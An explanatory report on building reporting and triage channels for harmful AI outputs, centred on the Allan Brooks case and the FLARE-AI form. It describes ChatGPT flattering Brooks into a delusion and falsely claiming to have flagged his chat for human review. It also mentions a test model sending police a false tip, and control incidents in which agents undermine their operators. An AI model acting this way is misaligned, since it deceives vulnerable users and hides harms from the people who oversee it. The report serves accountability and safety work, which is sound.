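# Designing intake and triage pipelines for reports of harmful AI outputs

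## Who receives reports of harmful AI outputs today

A reporting pipeline for harmful AI outputs is the set of forms, software and staff that an organisation uses to learn about and respond to cases where an AI system has given someone dangerous advice, produced an abusive image or taken a harmful action. Most use of chatbots and image generators is private, so the only witness is often the user or the person the output targets. AI developers, governments, volunteer databases and charities all run pipelines of some kind. Few of the methods are new. Fact-checkers, social media moderators and child-safety hotlines have sorted messages from the public for years and have most of the practical experience.

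A *report* is one message in which a person or program states that an AI system produced or did something harmful. The sender is the *reporter*.

### One report, stage by stage

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, sent such a report in May 2025. Over about three weeks, with constant encouragement from ChatGPT, he had come to believe that he had invented mathematics that could break the world's encryption, and he had written to the NSA and the Canadian police to warn them (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*). On 24 May he described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that the odds of it being right approached zero, and he realised that none of it was real.

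*Intake* covers everything from the moment a person decides to report until the report is in a queue. Brooks's first report never reached a queue. He told ChatGPT that the matter had to go to OpenAI, and ChatGPT replied that the system had marked the conversation for human review. ChatGPT had no means of doing this, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler explained after going through the whole exchange of more than a million words (Adler (2025), *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). The false confirmations were so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it had added the feature (Nolan (2025), *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). It had not. After his first attempt, Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team and offered full transcripts, and that report arrived.

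The next stage is *grouping* reports into cases. A *case* is a set of reports that seem to describe the same failure, which staff handle together. OpenAI had other messages it could have grouped with Brooks's. In March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human had, and Altman had asked colleagues to look into it (Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*). Nothing in the published accounts indicates that anyone connected Brooks's message with those emails.

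*Triage* means sorting reports by urgency (the *ranking* stage) and by who should handle them. A *reviewer* then reads each report and decides what happens to it. Whoever or whatever sorted Brooks's message seems to have mistaken it for a question about settings. After an automated screening message, he got instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it stored. He replied that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for his case to be passed to Trust & Safety or legal. Passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority is called *escalation*. The next reply explained that chatbots make things up and suggested that he click the thumbs-down button.

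A *reply* tells the reporter what happened. Milton quotes one from a support staffer who seemed to understand the problem and conceded "a critical failure in the safeguards". According to Adler, cited in Nolan, support never passed the case to Trust & Safety. Adler had left the company by then, so there may have been an internal referral that Brooks never heard about. The last stage is the *fix*. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which is less prone to flattery, but no public evidence links that change to Brooks's report.

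### The receivers

Brooks later told his story on Reddit, to *The New York Times* and, in November 2025, to a court. An amended complaint published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing short to rush ChatGPT to market. People typically report the same events to several places because no single receiver does everything they may want.

AI developers are the obvious first place to report harmful outputs, through feedback buttons, report forms and support inboxes. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these channels work. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT answers and got one reply, which did not address the harmful content (CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). The sample is small, and OpenAI may have read the other 19 reports without replying, but a reporter has no way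 to know. Some developers offer no such channel, and existing forms do not always capture what harm occurred (Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2026). The builders of FLARE-AI, a demonstration site for reporting AI flaws, consulted developers including Anthropic and Google while designing its form (MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

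Security bug bounties pay outsiders who find weaknesses in software. OpenAI opened one on the platform Bugcrowd in April 2023, and its launch rules excluded the content of model answers unless it also had a security effect. The exclusion reflects Wei and Heim's distinction between security work, which protects the AI system from outsiders, and safety work, which protects outsiders from the AI system. Brooks's report was about safety, so those rules would have excluded it however good his evidence was.

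Public incident databases collect events for others to study. Anyone can submit an incident to the volunteer-run AI Incident Database, whose numbered incidents had reached 1697 by September 2026. The newest entries on its front page at that time were all based on news stories, except for one based on a prosecutor's press release. One of the stories was a Kansas television report from October 2022 about a police officer who tracked his estranged wife. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically, so it misses harms that no journalist covers. Its entry on Brooks, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), groups seven articles as one incident. An AI system wrote the entry's labels, one of which lists "institutionalization" among the consequences, although Milton's long account of the case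 mentions no hospital stay for Brooks.

Governments mostly seek reports from companies. According to Wei and Heim, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. China's 2023 rule requires providers to open a channel for users and to report illegal content to the state. California's law puts duties on frontier developers above a legal threshold and sets up a hotline for the public. In October 2026, three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance with channels for developers to share *control incidents*, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes this guidance. Developers can be slow to report incidents. An Anthropic model under test sent a false tip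 to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but Anthropic did not notice until late September and told the police in early October.

Charities, helplines and support groups also receive reports, from people who want help more than they want a bug fixed. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, started the Human Line after a relative spent three weeks in hospital against his will. He looked for similar stories on Reddit and asked people to fill in a Google form. In the first week he wrote to about 25 people and got around 10 responses, six of which involved a death or a hospitalisation (Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives* (2026)). Because he sought out people in trouble, these numbers cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are. But within a week, and at almost no cost, he found that severe cases existed and that relatives would talk about them. The group now has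 around 200 members, and Brooks is one of its moderators.

Two hotlines that opened in September 2026 take reports from AI agents about suspected misbehaviour by other agents (Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026)).

Wei and Heim think several reporting channels are necessary, because knowledge of AI incidents is scattered among users, victims, companies and officials. The longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025), cites a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States, which estimated that the aviation regulator's records captured 91% of collisions. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that others had already submitted. The added information matters as much as the extra reports, because a duplicate often contains a detail the original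 lacks. These gains depend on the systems exchanging what they receive, and nothing in the handling of Brooks's story suggests that recipients of AI reports do so routinely.

### Why tiplines are the nearest precedent

Moderation on a public social network starts with scanning the content the platform holds, supplemented by user reports. Outsiders such as researchers and journalists can also read public posts. On encrypted services such as WhatsApp, only the people in a conversation can read it, so fact-checkers have to ask the public which rumours are spreading. They publish a number or an account, called a *tipline*, and people forward doubtful messages to it for checking.

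Outside the developer, a charity, regulator or database editor sees an AI system's output only if somebody in the conversation passes it on or the damage becomes visible in some other way. The reports they receive therefore depend on what people choose to send, and may differ greatly from what is happening overall. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. Michigan Public calculates that this is about 560,000 people a week, based on 800 million users. The Human Line has 200 members. The two figures measure different things, since signs of psychosis in a chat need not mean that the chatbot caused them, but the gap suggests how many cases voluntary reporting may miss. A proposed public AI hotline that would inform state attorneys general raises the same concern. Tech Policy Press' *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*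 concedes that callers may not resemble the general public, but argues that some information is still better than none.

The precedent breaks down in four places.

A failed attempt to reproduce an output is weak evidence that the reporter invented it. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a reviewer who enters the reporter's exact prompt may get a harmless answer, whereas a forwarded rumour is the same text on every phone. If a prompt produces the harmful output with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure with a 1% chance per try, a reviewer who makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of missing it, and needs 299 attempts to bring that below 5%. Outputs can also depend on context that the reviewer lacks. By the time Brooks asked about pi, ChatGPT could draw on details from a user's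 earlier chats, which a reviewer's fresh account would not contain. Wording matters too. When Brooks first asked Gemini about his theory, he did so enthusiastically and got an answer comparing him to Einstein. He got the verdict of near zero only when he later put the question as a neutral hypothetical.

**An AI developer can change the model that produced a harmful output.** The change reaches everyone who uses the model through the company's service, though not people who have already downloaded a copy. Fact-checkers can publish corrections and moderators can delete posts, but neither can stop people from writing more. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, after users complained in public. Such fixes are partial, however. OpenAI says its later work with more than 170 mental health experts cut improper responses to users in distress by 65 to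 80%, which leaves 20 to 35% of them. Users can also object to a fix. Before GPT-5 replaced the flattering model, some users who had grown attached to it held virtual funerals for their chatbot partners.

**The developer can often read the chat.** This is the largest difference from the tipline, and only the developer has this access. When OpenAI's systems detect a user planning to harm others, they route the conversation to a small team that can ban the account or, if the threat is imminent, refer it to the police (OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*). Automated monitoring for signs of self-harm can also lead to a message to a person the user has named in advance (OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*). A report can therefore direct the company to evidence it already holds. Adler ran OpenAI's own detection tools on a stretch of more than 200 messages from Brooks's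 chat. They marked 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattery of his uniqueness, Milton writes. This evidence was available and could have moved Brooks's email to the top of a queue, but in Adler's view the signal was not connected to the rest of OpenAI's safety work. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer has no such record and is in the same position as the fact-checker.

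**The reporter may have prompted the output.** Unlike people who forward a rumour, who have usually received it from someone else, people who report an AI output have often helped to produce it, sometimes deliberately. CCDH's testers used an account for a fictional 13-year-old to prompt the answers they reported. Their reports were evidence of a *flaw*, a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a violation of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has occurred. Brooks reported an *incident*, a real event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. Both deserve a reviewer's time, but only the incident report may involve a person who needs help today. Many reporters will fall somewhere between deliberately prompting an output and playing no part in it. Brooks himself came to see that his questions had been leading.

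### Seven choices for every operator

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, among them aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and reduced their design to seven dimensions. Anyone who opens a channel settles all seven, deliberately or by default. (Their own use of "incident" is wider than the one above and takes in near misses.)

| Dimension | Options | Example |
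|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | US guidance on control incidents aims at learning; Brooks's lawsuit aims at accountability |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | In China users report to the provider, and the provider reports illegal content to the state |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | A conventional bug bounty takes only security |
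| Level of risk | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss, harm event | CCDH reported hazards; Brooks reported a harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | California's law binds frontier developers; the public may call or not |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA can guarantee anonymity to people who report aviation problems |
| Action afterwards | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | The AI Incident Database publishes its entries |

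The first choice, between learning and accountability, constrains most of the others. A system can in theory serve both, but Wei and Heim found few that do, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. Hoefer sees the same difficulty in the new federal channels, because a frank account of what failed and when engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. In Brooks's case, for example, the one reply that took his report seriously also made him decide to sue, and a company lawyer could easily conclude that the canned answers were safer.

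The Federal Aviation Administration can punish airlines and pilots, so it had NASA, which cannot, run its voluntary reporting system. Wei and Heim call this arrangement the gold standard for voluntary reporting. AI developers who collect reports themselves have no such separation, since the company that reads the complaint also built the product and may have to defend it in court.

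## Designing the form and the channel

A form that first asked whether anyone had already been harmed would have made Allan Brooks's report much harder to mistake for a question about settings. A form's questions limit what a reviewer can later do with a report, and who sees those questions depends on the channel.

### What existing forms ask

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 AI reporting systems field by field in *FLARE-AI* and found that their forms have little in common. The 12 include systems belonging to developers, incident databases and security bodies. Among the security bodies are the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC), which helps companies fix software weaknesses that they share, and MITRE, an American non-profit that tracks attacks on AI systems. The OECD's system is a framework that a few governments use to exchange information, and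 it has no public form. In the summer of 2025, the team also showed early versions of its own form, FLARE-AI, to 49 experts from 32 organisations.

| Form | Accepts | Fields in all | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Report Content | Safety incidents | 12–15 | 6–9 | No |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Security weaknesses | 7 | 4 | No |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Security weaknesses | 9–20 | 5 | Yes |
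| CERT/CC | Security weaknesses | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 53 | 15 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Flaws and incidents | 19 | 7 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Flaws and incidents | 17–30 | 6 | Yes |

Only three of the 12 existing systems accept anonymous reports, which matters to anyone who fears retaliation. OpenAI's Report Content form, the one that would have suited Brooks, covers eight kinds of information, the fewest of any form in the survey, while the OECD framework covers 21.

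Longpre and colleagues found five design problems. Many people who look for AI flaws for a living did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed, so an ordinary user has little chance of finding them. Those who do find a form must work out whether it accepts their problem. Google, for example, defines four types of prompt attack but accepts only three of them in its bounty programme. Most forms also lack questions about details that reviewers need to act. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients called this information critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

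The fourth problem is that reports tend to stay with whoever receives them. The team found little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when the same trick probably works on a competitor's model. The MIT AI Risk Initiative estimates that someone who wanted to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms. Many people don't bother. Longpre told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that flaws go quietly to one developer by email and disappear, or end up on social media. The last problem is that only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave any guidance on real or synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

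### What a reviewer needs to reproduce a failure

A report needs to include more than the model's name. "Claude", for instance, covers several model families, each with multiple versions. Some versions can run with or without extended thinking. People use Claude through Anthropic's website, through a programming interface (API), or inside another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. Each route can add hidden instructions and filters, so the same question may get a harmful answer in one place and a refusal in another. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, the version, the access route and the reporter's location, since laws differ between countries. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

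A reviewer also needs the conversation, including everything before the harmful answer, because a model responds to the whole exchange. The reviewer needs the relevant settings too, including any custom instructions, whether the chatbot could draw on memories of earlier chats, which files or outside services the user had connected, and, for reports from programmers, how much randomness they allowed. The time of the exchange also helps, because developers change hosted models without users noticing, and the problem may already be fixed in the version the reviewer tests.

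Another useful field is how many times the reporter tried and how often the failure came back. If the harmful answer appeared in 3 of 10 tries, the best estimate of its rate is 30%, and a reviewer would need 9 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Ten tries is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 7%, in which case the reviewer would need a little over 40 attempts. That is still far fewer than the 299 needed for a 1% failure rate, and it gives the reviewer some idea of when to stop. These estimates hold only if the reviewer can recreate the reporter's context. The field should be optional, because someone like Brooks should not have to trigger the delusion again to fill it in.

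Many reporters can supply almost none of this. A woman who finds a fake nude image of herself has the image and may know who sent it, but she doesn't know the prompt, model or version. Security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI asked for an "unknown" option for such fields, and the final form has one. Without that option, people guess, and a wrong model name wastes more of a reviewer's time than a blank field.

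### The FLARE-AI form, step by step

FLARE-AI grew out of an earlier proposal by many of the same researchers. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) called for standard flaw reports and a central office to pass them to everyone affected. The FLARE-AI site is open source, and its form has eight steps.

In step 1, the reporter answers three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves CSAM. A yes to the CSAM question stops the normal process. The other two answers determine the report's type. It is a security incident if harm has occurred and an attacker could exploit the flaw, a real-world incident if harm has occurred but an attacker could not exploit the flaw, a vulnerability if an attacker could exploit it but no harm has occurred, and a hazard if neither applies.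 Reporters don't need to know these terms. Their answers determine which later questions the form shows, so someone reporting bad medical advice does not have to describe an attacker's methods.

The question about bad intent is harder to answer than it looks, and a wrong answer leads to the wrong set of questions. Almost any flaw can be used maliciously, but a person in distress after weeks with a flattering chatbot has little reason to think about attackers.

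In step 2, reporters give their contact details and identify the affected system. Later steps cover the harm, the evidence and what the reporter plans to publish. The team moved the harm categories ahead of the free description because experts thought the categories would help people decide what to write. Choosing a broad category such as "psychological" opens narrower ones with definitions. The form asks about severity separately for the individual and for society, because academics had pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation can look minor in one chat but be severe across millions.

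The six required fields are the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact, the time and an identifier for the reporter. The full version has up to 30 fields. Requiring an identifier seems to conflict with the paper's statement that contact details are optional, but the paper also mentions scrambled identifiers, so a code is presumably enough.

In step 8, the reporter downloads the report and chooses who should get it. The form pre-selects developers, security bodies and databases that match the reporter's answers. The site stores nothing by default, and the reporter can keep the file without sending it to anyone. The file is in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information so that a program can read it and link it to other data. This lets a receiving organisation load the report into its own system without retyping it.

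Machine-readable fields can still be wrong. The paper's sample report describes an attack that copied part of the internal workings of OpenAI models. Its free-text description names the models ada and babbage, but the structured field for the affected system lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo. Software that sorted reports by that field would not connect this one with ada or babbage. Reviewers should check the structured fields against the description before relying on them.

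The version that opened on 1 July 2026 was a demo. The paper mentions dozens of possible recipients, but according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, and the team was still building the other connections. One connection leads to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating repairs. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC staff review each report and contact the affected companies if it warrants action. They can also give the flaw a public catalogue number. The team does not appear to have announced full routing since the demo opened.

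Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination. The usability sessions involved security researchers who filed flaws they had already found. The 49 experts came from developers, universities, databases and similar bodies, and the paper lists no group of ordinary users or victims among them. There is therefore good reason to think a professional can complete the form, but no evidence either way about someone in Brooks's position. A successful form may also attract a flood of reports, many of them minor, as Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, warns in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026).

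### Attaching the conversation with consent

A report button inside the product prevents most missing details, because the developer's servers already hold the conversation, model version, settings and time. The user only has to say what was wrong. Google excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and other content problems from its AI bug bounty and asks people to report them through the product, with details of the model and context, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

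Collecting the whole conversation with a report reduces the user's privacy. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a help page for its consumer products, explains that when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's identity before using it, and may train models on it. Someone who objects to one bad sentence about a medicine may therefore share an hour of conversation about their illness, and perhaps about family members who did not consent.

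Separating the feedback from the account protects the user, but it seems to rule out a personal reply. A reviewer who reads that the user is in danger may be unable to reach them. A thumbs-down is therefore a poor way to report an incident, although OpenAI's support desk suggested that Brooks use one.

Anthropic leaves out the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive from conversations sent as feedback, unless the user has copied it into the chat. This protects other people's documents, but it can also remove the cause of a failure. If instructions hidden in a document made the model misbehave, the reviewer would see the misbehaviour but not the document. Anthropic's page for business customers adds that the company does not train on their data by default but may train on conversations they send as feedback. Owners of team accounts can turn off the feedback buttons, in which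 case an employee who gets a harmful answer may have to find another way to report it.

A better report button would open a panel showing the flagged answer, the messages before it and the technical details, and let the user remove passages before sending anything. Removing text may hide the cause of the problem, so the form should record where text was removed. The user would then decide separately whether staff may investigate, whether staff may contact them, and whether the company may use the conversation for training. Only permission to investigate is necessary for handling a report.

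Reports to outside organizations need even more care, because a charity or database has no reason to hold a user's whole chat history. Developers asked the FLARE-AI team for a way to generate a link to the session automatically. With such a link, the outside organization could receive a short description and a code that only the developer could use to open the conversation. The developer would have to preserve the conversation from the moment the user creates the code, or its normal deletion schedule might erase it.

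### Child sexual abuse material

More evidence is better for almost every kind of report, but not for reports of CSAM. In many places, possessing CSAM is illegal whatever the holder's purpose, so a well-meaning reporter who takes a screenshot can commit an offence. Sending the image to a reviewer can be a further offence, and the reviewer's organisation then possesses it too. Reviewers usually enter the same prompt to see whether the failure recurs, but a reviewer who does this for a CSAM report may be producing illegal material.

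The form must therefore ask about CSAM before it offers any box for text or files. If the reporter answers yes, FLARE-AI does not accept the report and lists the authorities to contact, including the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. A separate question at the start will not catch every case, since people may describe the same image as sexual content, harm to children or a violation of human rights. Child-safety experts asked for the warning to appear under all three headings, and the team agreed. Developers also wanted the reporter to confirm, in a final check, that nothing illegal is attached. Adding a "not sure" answer and treating it as a yes would be sensible, because nobody can reliably tell the age of a person in a synthetic image.

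A developer that turns away every CSAM report may not learn promptly that its model produces this material. The child-safety experts proposed two tracks. The evidence would go to the proper authority, and a second report, without images, prompts or a detailed description, would go to the flaw-reporting system to identify the model involved. Some of the experts would have removed all free text from the second report. The paper describes FLARE-AI as blocking CSAM reports entirely, which is the safer choice for a small project without specialist lawyers. A large developer has the staff to run both tracks and has more to lose if it doesn't hear about the problem.

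Unlike a web form, an in-product button can automatically copy the conversation into a feedback store, which may put an illegal image where ordinary reviewers and engineers can open it. When the user selects a child-safety category, the button should send only a reference to the conversation, and send it to the specialist team.

### Buttons, forms, inboxes and bots

| Channel | Who can use it | What it records without asking | Main weakness |
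|---|---|---|---|
| In-product button | People with access to the chat | Conversation, model, settings, time | Useless to a victim outside the chat |
| Web form | Anyone who finds it | Very little | Each added question may cost some reports |
| Email | Anyone with the address | Sender and time | Staff or software must guess what the message is about |
| Messaging bot | Anyone with the app | Forwarded text and images, usually a phone number | No model version or settings |

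A developer needs at least a report button for users who have just seen a harmful answer, and a web form for people who may not have an account, such as relatives, teachers, researchers and people who appear in fake images. Email works as a fallback for people who can't manage the form, but only if someone checks the inbox for safety reports. Several developers run two or three addresses for different kinds of problem, so the reporter has to work out which one to use.

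Charities and public bodies can't put a report button in someone else's product, so a messaging bot may be their best option. Fact-checkers have used such bots for years. Meedan, a non-profit that makes software for fact-checkers, began running WhatsApp tiplines with partners in India, Brazil and Africa in October 2019. The tiplines received more than 180,000 submissions in about their first eight months. An editor at India Today recalled that thousands of messages used to inundate the team before the tiplines started.

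Meedan's tiplines used a bot with a menu to respond to people before their messages reached fact-checkers. The menu explained what the service was for, gave people immediate access to frequently requested material, and showed them how to submit a new rumour. According to Meedan, this reduced the number of messages that fact-checkers could not act on. By the end of 2020, ten tiplines had served more than 600,000 users. Meedan concluded that clear scripts and up-to-date menus brought in better submissions. Its staff reviewed tipline data every week and advised the partners on their menus.

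Meedan published no percentage for the reduction and had an interest in the result, since it built the software, and WhatsApp and Facebook supported the project. The proportion of usable messages also rose after the outbreak of COVID-19, when people had more urgent things to ask, so the menus may not explain all of the improvement. But the mechanism is plausible and easy to copy. A menu for AI reports could begin with "someone is in danger now", followed by "an AI gave harmful advice", "there is a fake image of me" and "I have a problem with my account". If Brooks had used such a menu, a question about settings and a report of psychological harm would have gone to different queues before anyone read them. People in distress should be able to skip the menu and write freely, because some will not see an option that fits their situation.

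Reports from every channel should be stored as the same kind of record. Otherwise, a mother's email and her son's thumbs-down about the same conversation will end up in separate systems.

### Confirmations that a chatbot cannot invent

A good reporting channel doesn't help people who wrongly believe they have already used it. Nolan reports that ChatGPT falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversation, calling the matter a "high-severity incident". When Brooks asked for proof, according to Futurism, ChatGPT also falsely claimed that the conversation had triggered an automatic process inside the company. A more trusting person would have stopped there, and OpenAI would have had no sign that a report was missing.

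Only the reporting system may confirm a report. When a user asks a chatbot to report something, the chatbot can say that it is unable to and point to the report button, or the developer can connect it to a real reporting function. If it is connected, the software should save the record before issuing a reference number. The product should display the number outside the chat text, where the model cannot write, because the model could make up a number inside the chat. The user should be able to look the number up on a separate page.

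Before release, developers can test whether the model falsely claims to have filed a report. They ask it to alert the company, wording the request in many ways, and check each claim of success against the log of saved reports. Any claim without a matching record is a failure. The tests should include long, emotional conversations, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a chat grows longer, and people are most likely to ask for help in those chats. The same rule applies to a charity whose messaging bot runs on a language model. Prewritten sentences are safer than generated ones for any message that promises action.

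### Where rules require a channel

In the European Union, the closest thing to a general duty to accept reports is Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. Hosting services must let anyone notify them of content the sender considers illegal, confirm receipt and tell the sender what they decided. The article fits chatbots badly. It covers information that a service stores for its users, but the model generates a chatbot's answers. The notice must give the exact location of the content, such as a web address, and a private chat has no address that an outsider could open. Finally, much harmful output is legal, including the praise that fed Brooks's delusion. Article 16 works better for images and conversations that users publish on a provider's site.

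On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the same Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the duties that now apply to ChatGPT's search function: risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, data access and transparency reports. OpenAI must comply by the end of December 2026, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026). A reporting form could count as a measure to reduce risk, but the list does not include one. Article 12 may help users more, because it requires online intermediaries, including search engines, to offer a contact point that does not rely solely on automated tools, though it does not guarantee that the person who answers will understand the report.

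Article 15 of China's 2023 rule on generative AI requires providers to give users a complaint channel, publish their procedure and response times, handle complaints promptly and report the outcome to the person who complained. The rule covers services offered to the public in mainland China.

Since early 2024, Google Play has required apps built around AI-generated content to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Apple's App Store requires a reporting mechanism in apps with user-generated content, but it is unclear whether that category includes a chatbot's own answers. Neither policy covers websites or models that people download and run themselves.

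Knight reports that a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for AI flaw reports and keep a central database of the reports. Until rules converge, the field for the reporter's country is worth keeping on the form. Developers asked Longpre and colleagues for this field with the Digital Services Act in mind, because they cannot otherwise tell which duties a report has triggered.

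## Getting people to report, and to report honestly

Most people who come across something harmful online do not report it to the platform. Snap's *Back to school and the importance of reporting safety issues* describes a company survey of teenagers and young adults in six countries. Of those who had faced an online risk, nearly 60% talked to someone or sought help, but only 22% reported it to the platform, and 17% told nobody. The reporting rate may be even lower for chatbots, because someone in Brooks's position can go weeks without knowing that anything is wrong.

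A report takes time and can be embarrassing or even risky, so an operator has to think about what the reporter gets in exchange.

### What the reporter gets back

People who forward a rumour to a tipline want to know whether it is true, and they get an answer. If fact-checkers have already checked the claim, the tipline's bot can send the answer at once. New claims take longer, generally a couple of days in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025), a study of 580 claims from 451 people.

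User reports on social media platforms, called *flags*, usually get little response. YouTube shows a thank-you pop-up and nothing more, according to *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023). Facebook has a page where users can look up their past flags, but *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025) found that the page was hard to locate and often wasn't where Facebook's own help pages said it was. X had no obvious way to follow a report. The writer Jaclyn Friedman, quoted in PEN America's *Shouting into the Void*, kept reporting abuse because not reporting seemed worse, "but it feels like shouting into a void". People who can't find out what happened to a report may send it again, and handling the duplicates uses up some of the money the operator saved by not replying.

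An AI pipeline can work more like the tipline than the flag by answering the people who report. Someone who reports dangerous advice about a medicine usually also wants to know the right advice. A prewritten answer for each common type of harm can go out within seconds, before a reviewer opens the report. Brooks could have learned straight away that a chatbot can't verify a mathematical discovery and that other people had been through the same thing. The answer may miss the point, as the instructions about settings did, or the reporter may assume the matter is closed. The bot should save the report before answering and say that a person will still read it.

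Few experiments have tested what makes people use a tipline. The nearest is *Fact Checking Chatbot* (Lim, 2024), which tested a chatbot backed by three different fact-checkers (the government, news outlets and an AI) on 527 Singapore residents. The chatbot helped overall, but people who said they trusted the government highly were less inclined to follow it when the government endorsed it. The study tested whether people follow an answer, not whether they ask for one, but the result is a reason not to choose a hotline's sponsor based on polls of whom people trust. Meedan's *Promoting WhatsApp tiplines* offers practical advice from advertising campaigns in November 2020, such as using the local language and having staff ready before the ads run, but gives no figures for the effect.

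The evidence on timing is better. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, tested ways to increase reporting on video-sharing platforms. Making the report option more prominent helped a little. A prompt that appeared only when someone commented on or disliked a video raised the share of participants who made a report from 2% to 22%, and the reports were no less accurate. Ofcom also looked at whether people finished their reports and gave the platform enough information to act (*Online Trials Appendix 2 Reporting Mechanisms*, 2022). Participants in a trial may be more willing to report than people at home, but even a fraction of this effect would be useful. A chatbot could ask after each thumbs-down whether the answer might hurt someone, and open the report panel if the user says yes. The operator would then need enough reviewers for several times as many reports.

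### Why people flag, and why they stop

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them from marginalised groups, who had flagged something within the past month. They usually flagged to protect others, and more than half thought every user had a duty to flag. Hardly any of them consulted the platform's rules. They used their own conscience to decide that a post was bad and then picked the closest category, so the category on a report is weak evidence of which rule the content broke.

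People who had flagged posts had very different ideas of what happened next. Some thought that software removed the posts automatically, and others that a person checked each one. One man "liked" offensive posts so that they would spread, attract more flags and get reviewed faster. Nobody had told him how the queue worked, so he was adding to the harm. Several people said that hearing nothing back, or being promised action that never came, made them less likely to flag again. When asked what they would prefer, they described something like parcel tracking.

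The interviews can't show how many people give up, since everyone in the sample was still flagging. But they are consistent with the cyberbullying research summarised in Temple University's *Why Don't We Report Cyberbullying?*, which found that bystanders were more likely to report when they believed it made a difference. Bystanders also reported more when they felt responsible, when the button was easy to reach and when they could stay anonymous.

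Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, asked 2,936 American adults to flag a post using one of 54 randomly assigned form designs. Adding a text box raised people's average rating of how well they could express their objection from 4.94 to 5.67, and their rating of the effort required from 3.66 to 3.86. Showing the platform's guidelines made the process seem more transparent. No design changed how likely people said they were to flag again. But the designs did not vary what happened after the flag, which was what participants most wanted to change. Of their suggestions, 29% asked for timely reviews and notice of the outcome. The evidence that replies bring reporters back is therefore mostly self-reported. A developer with a report button could test this in a few weeks by sending updates to a random half of its reporters.

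Reporters are right that a report can matter. In a field experiment described in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) reported randomly chosen hateful posts on Twitter, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. The users who wrote the posts were no less likely to post hate again, so an honest update to reporters should not promise more than removal.

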